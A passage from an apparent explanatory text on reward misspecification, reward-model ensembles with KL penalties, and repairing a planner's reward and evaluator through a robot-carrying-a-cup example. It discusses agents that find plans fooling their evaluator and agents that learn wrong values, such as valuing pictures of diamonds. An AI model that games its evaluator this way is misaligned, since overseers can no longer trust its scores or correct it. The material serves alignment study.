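An answer that the model now gives 55 times as often as before loses about 4β points. The ensembles needed a β of only 0.01, which takes 0.04 points from this answer, and the penalty did not noticeably reduce the final gold score. With a single reward model and flipped labels, preventing overoptimization required a β of 0.2, which takes 0.8 points from the same answer and clearly reduced performance.

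An ensemble can detect only the mistakes its members don't share. These five shared their training data and pretrained base model, so all five would probably pick up any bias in that data, such as a preference for long answers, and would agree on a bad answer. The experiment's flipped labels don't test for this, because random flips don't teach every model the same wrong preference.

Limiting optimization with a KL penalty, early stopping or fewer samples works even for shared mistakes, but it leaves them in the reward. It also gives up some of the improvement that a sound reward would have produced. If the fault is a poor critic or too little search, a limit only makes the system worse. A limit is most useful as a temporary measure while the designers look for the mistake.

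### The case against searching for high scores

Some alignment researchers think that repairing evaluators one mistake at a time is the wrong approach for very capable systems. They object to building an agent whose goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, because for such an agent a plan that fools the evaluator is as good as one that deserves its score, and often easier to find. The evaluator would therefore have to be right about every plan the agent could think of, including plans designed to mislead it.

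One proposed alternative is an agent that cares about the outcome itself, rather than an estimate of it. For example, an agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid errors in its estimates of diamond production, because a plan based on an error produces fewer diamonds, whereas an agent that wants a high estimate has a reason to look for such errors. The agent that wants diamonds can still compare a few plans and pick the one that seems best. It will sometimes be wrong, but it will not search for its own mistakes. On this view, its values need not be perfect, just as two people can both care about doing well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning.

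Critics reply that the same difficulty returns when someone has to put those values into the agent. If the trainers reward an agent for holding a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, because they mistake the picture for real diamonds, the agent may learn to value pictures and will then pursue them with all its skill. The designers are no better off than if the agent had fooled an evaluator, even though it isn't fooling itself. Critics add that a good evaluator could examine how the agent arrived at a plan and reject any plan that came from looking for the evaluator's weaknesses.

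Defenders answer that their approach has only one problem to solve, which is training the agent to have the intended motivation. An agent that seeks high scores needs that training too, and it also needs an evaluator that it can't exploit for as long as it operates. Critics respond that both problems come from the difficulty of judging an agent's plans accurately, so trainers who could judge plans well enough to instil the right values would already have most of a robust evaluator. Defenders doubt this, because judging plans during training may be much easier than judging the plans of a more capable agent later.

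The defenders are right that stronger search exploits a fixed evaluator's errors more, as the results on overoptimization show. But the CoinRun network that Langosco and colleagues trained on a correct reward still ignored the coin, which supports the critics' view that values are hard to instill. Nobody has yet shown how to reliably give a network a chosen value, so for now the defenders' argument is a better reason to limit how widely a planner searches than to build a different kind of planner.

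### Repairing a planner with both errors

The robot that takes the stairs has both errors. It uses reward 1, which ignores breakage, and its evaluator estimates that the stairs take 2 minutes when they take 8. The cup breaks on the stairs and in the fast corridor, but not on the slow route.

The slow route has a higher R than the stairs (4 versus 2) but a lower V (4 versus 8), which is an evaluator error. It has a lower R than the corridor (4 versus 7) even though its outcome is better, which is a reward error.

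| Stage | R: corridor, slow, stairs | V: corridor, slow, stairs | Route taken | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 7, 4, 2 | 7, 4, 8 | Stairs | Broken |
| Only the evaluator repaired | 7, 4, 2 | 7, 4, 2 | Corridor | Broken |
| Only the reward repaired | −13, 4, −18 | −13, 4, 6 | Stairs | Broken |
| Both repaired | −13, 4, −18 | −13, 4, −18 | Slow | Intact |

In the third row, the designers have switched to reward 2 and retrained the evaluator. It has learned that cups break in the corridor, but its training data included few trips on the stairs. It still estimates that a trip on the stairs takes 2 minutes and has a 10% risk of breakage, which gives 10 − 2 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.

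Neither repair is enough alone, but the designers should normally start with the reward. The reward determines what the evaluator has to predict, so an evaluator trained to predict reward 1 would need retraining once the reward changed. Repairing the evaluator first would also make the robot better at pursuing the flawed reward, so it would break cups more efficiently. But data about the world, such as how long the stairs take, are useful under any reward and worth collecting straight away. In the meantime, the designers can bar the robot from the stairs.

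After changing the reward, they should check that it ranks the outcomes of new trips correctly, including kinds of damage they did not consider when writing it. After repairing the evaluator, they should confirm that both R and V now rank the slow route above the stairs. Then they should repeat the three-curve test in buildings the robot has not trained in, using the share of cups that arrive intact as U.

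Finally, someone should look for routes where V is much higher than the reward the robot earns, as the new adversaries did with KataGo, because a robot that has learned to avoid one staircase may still take another.
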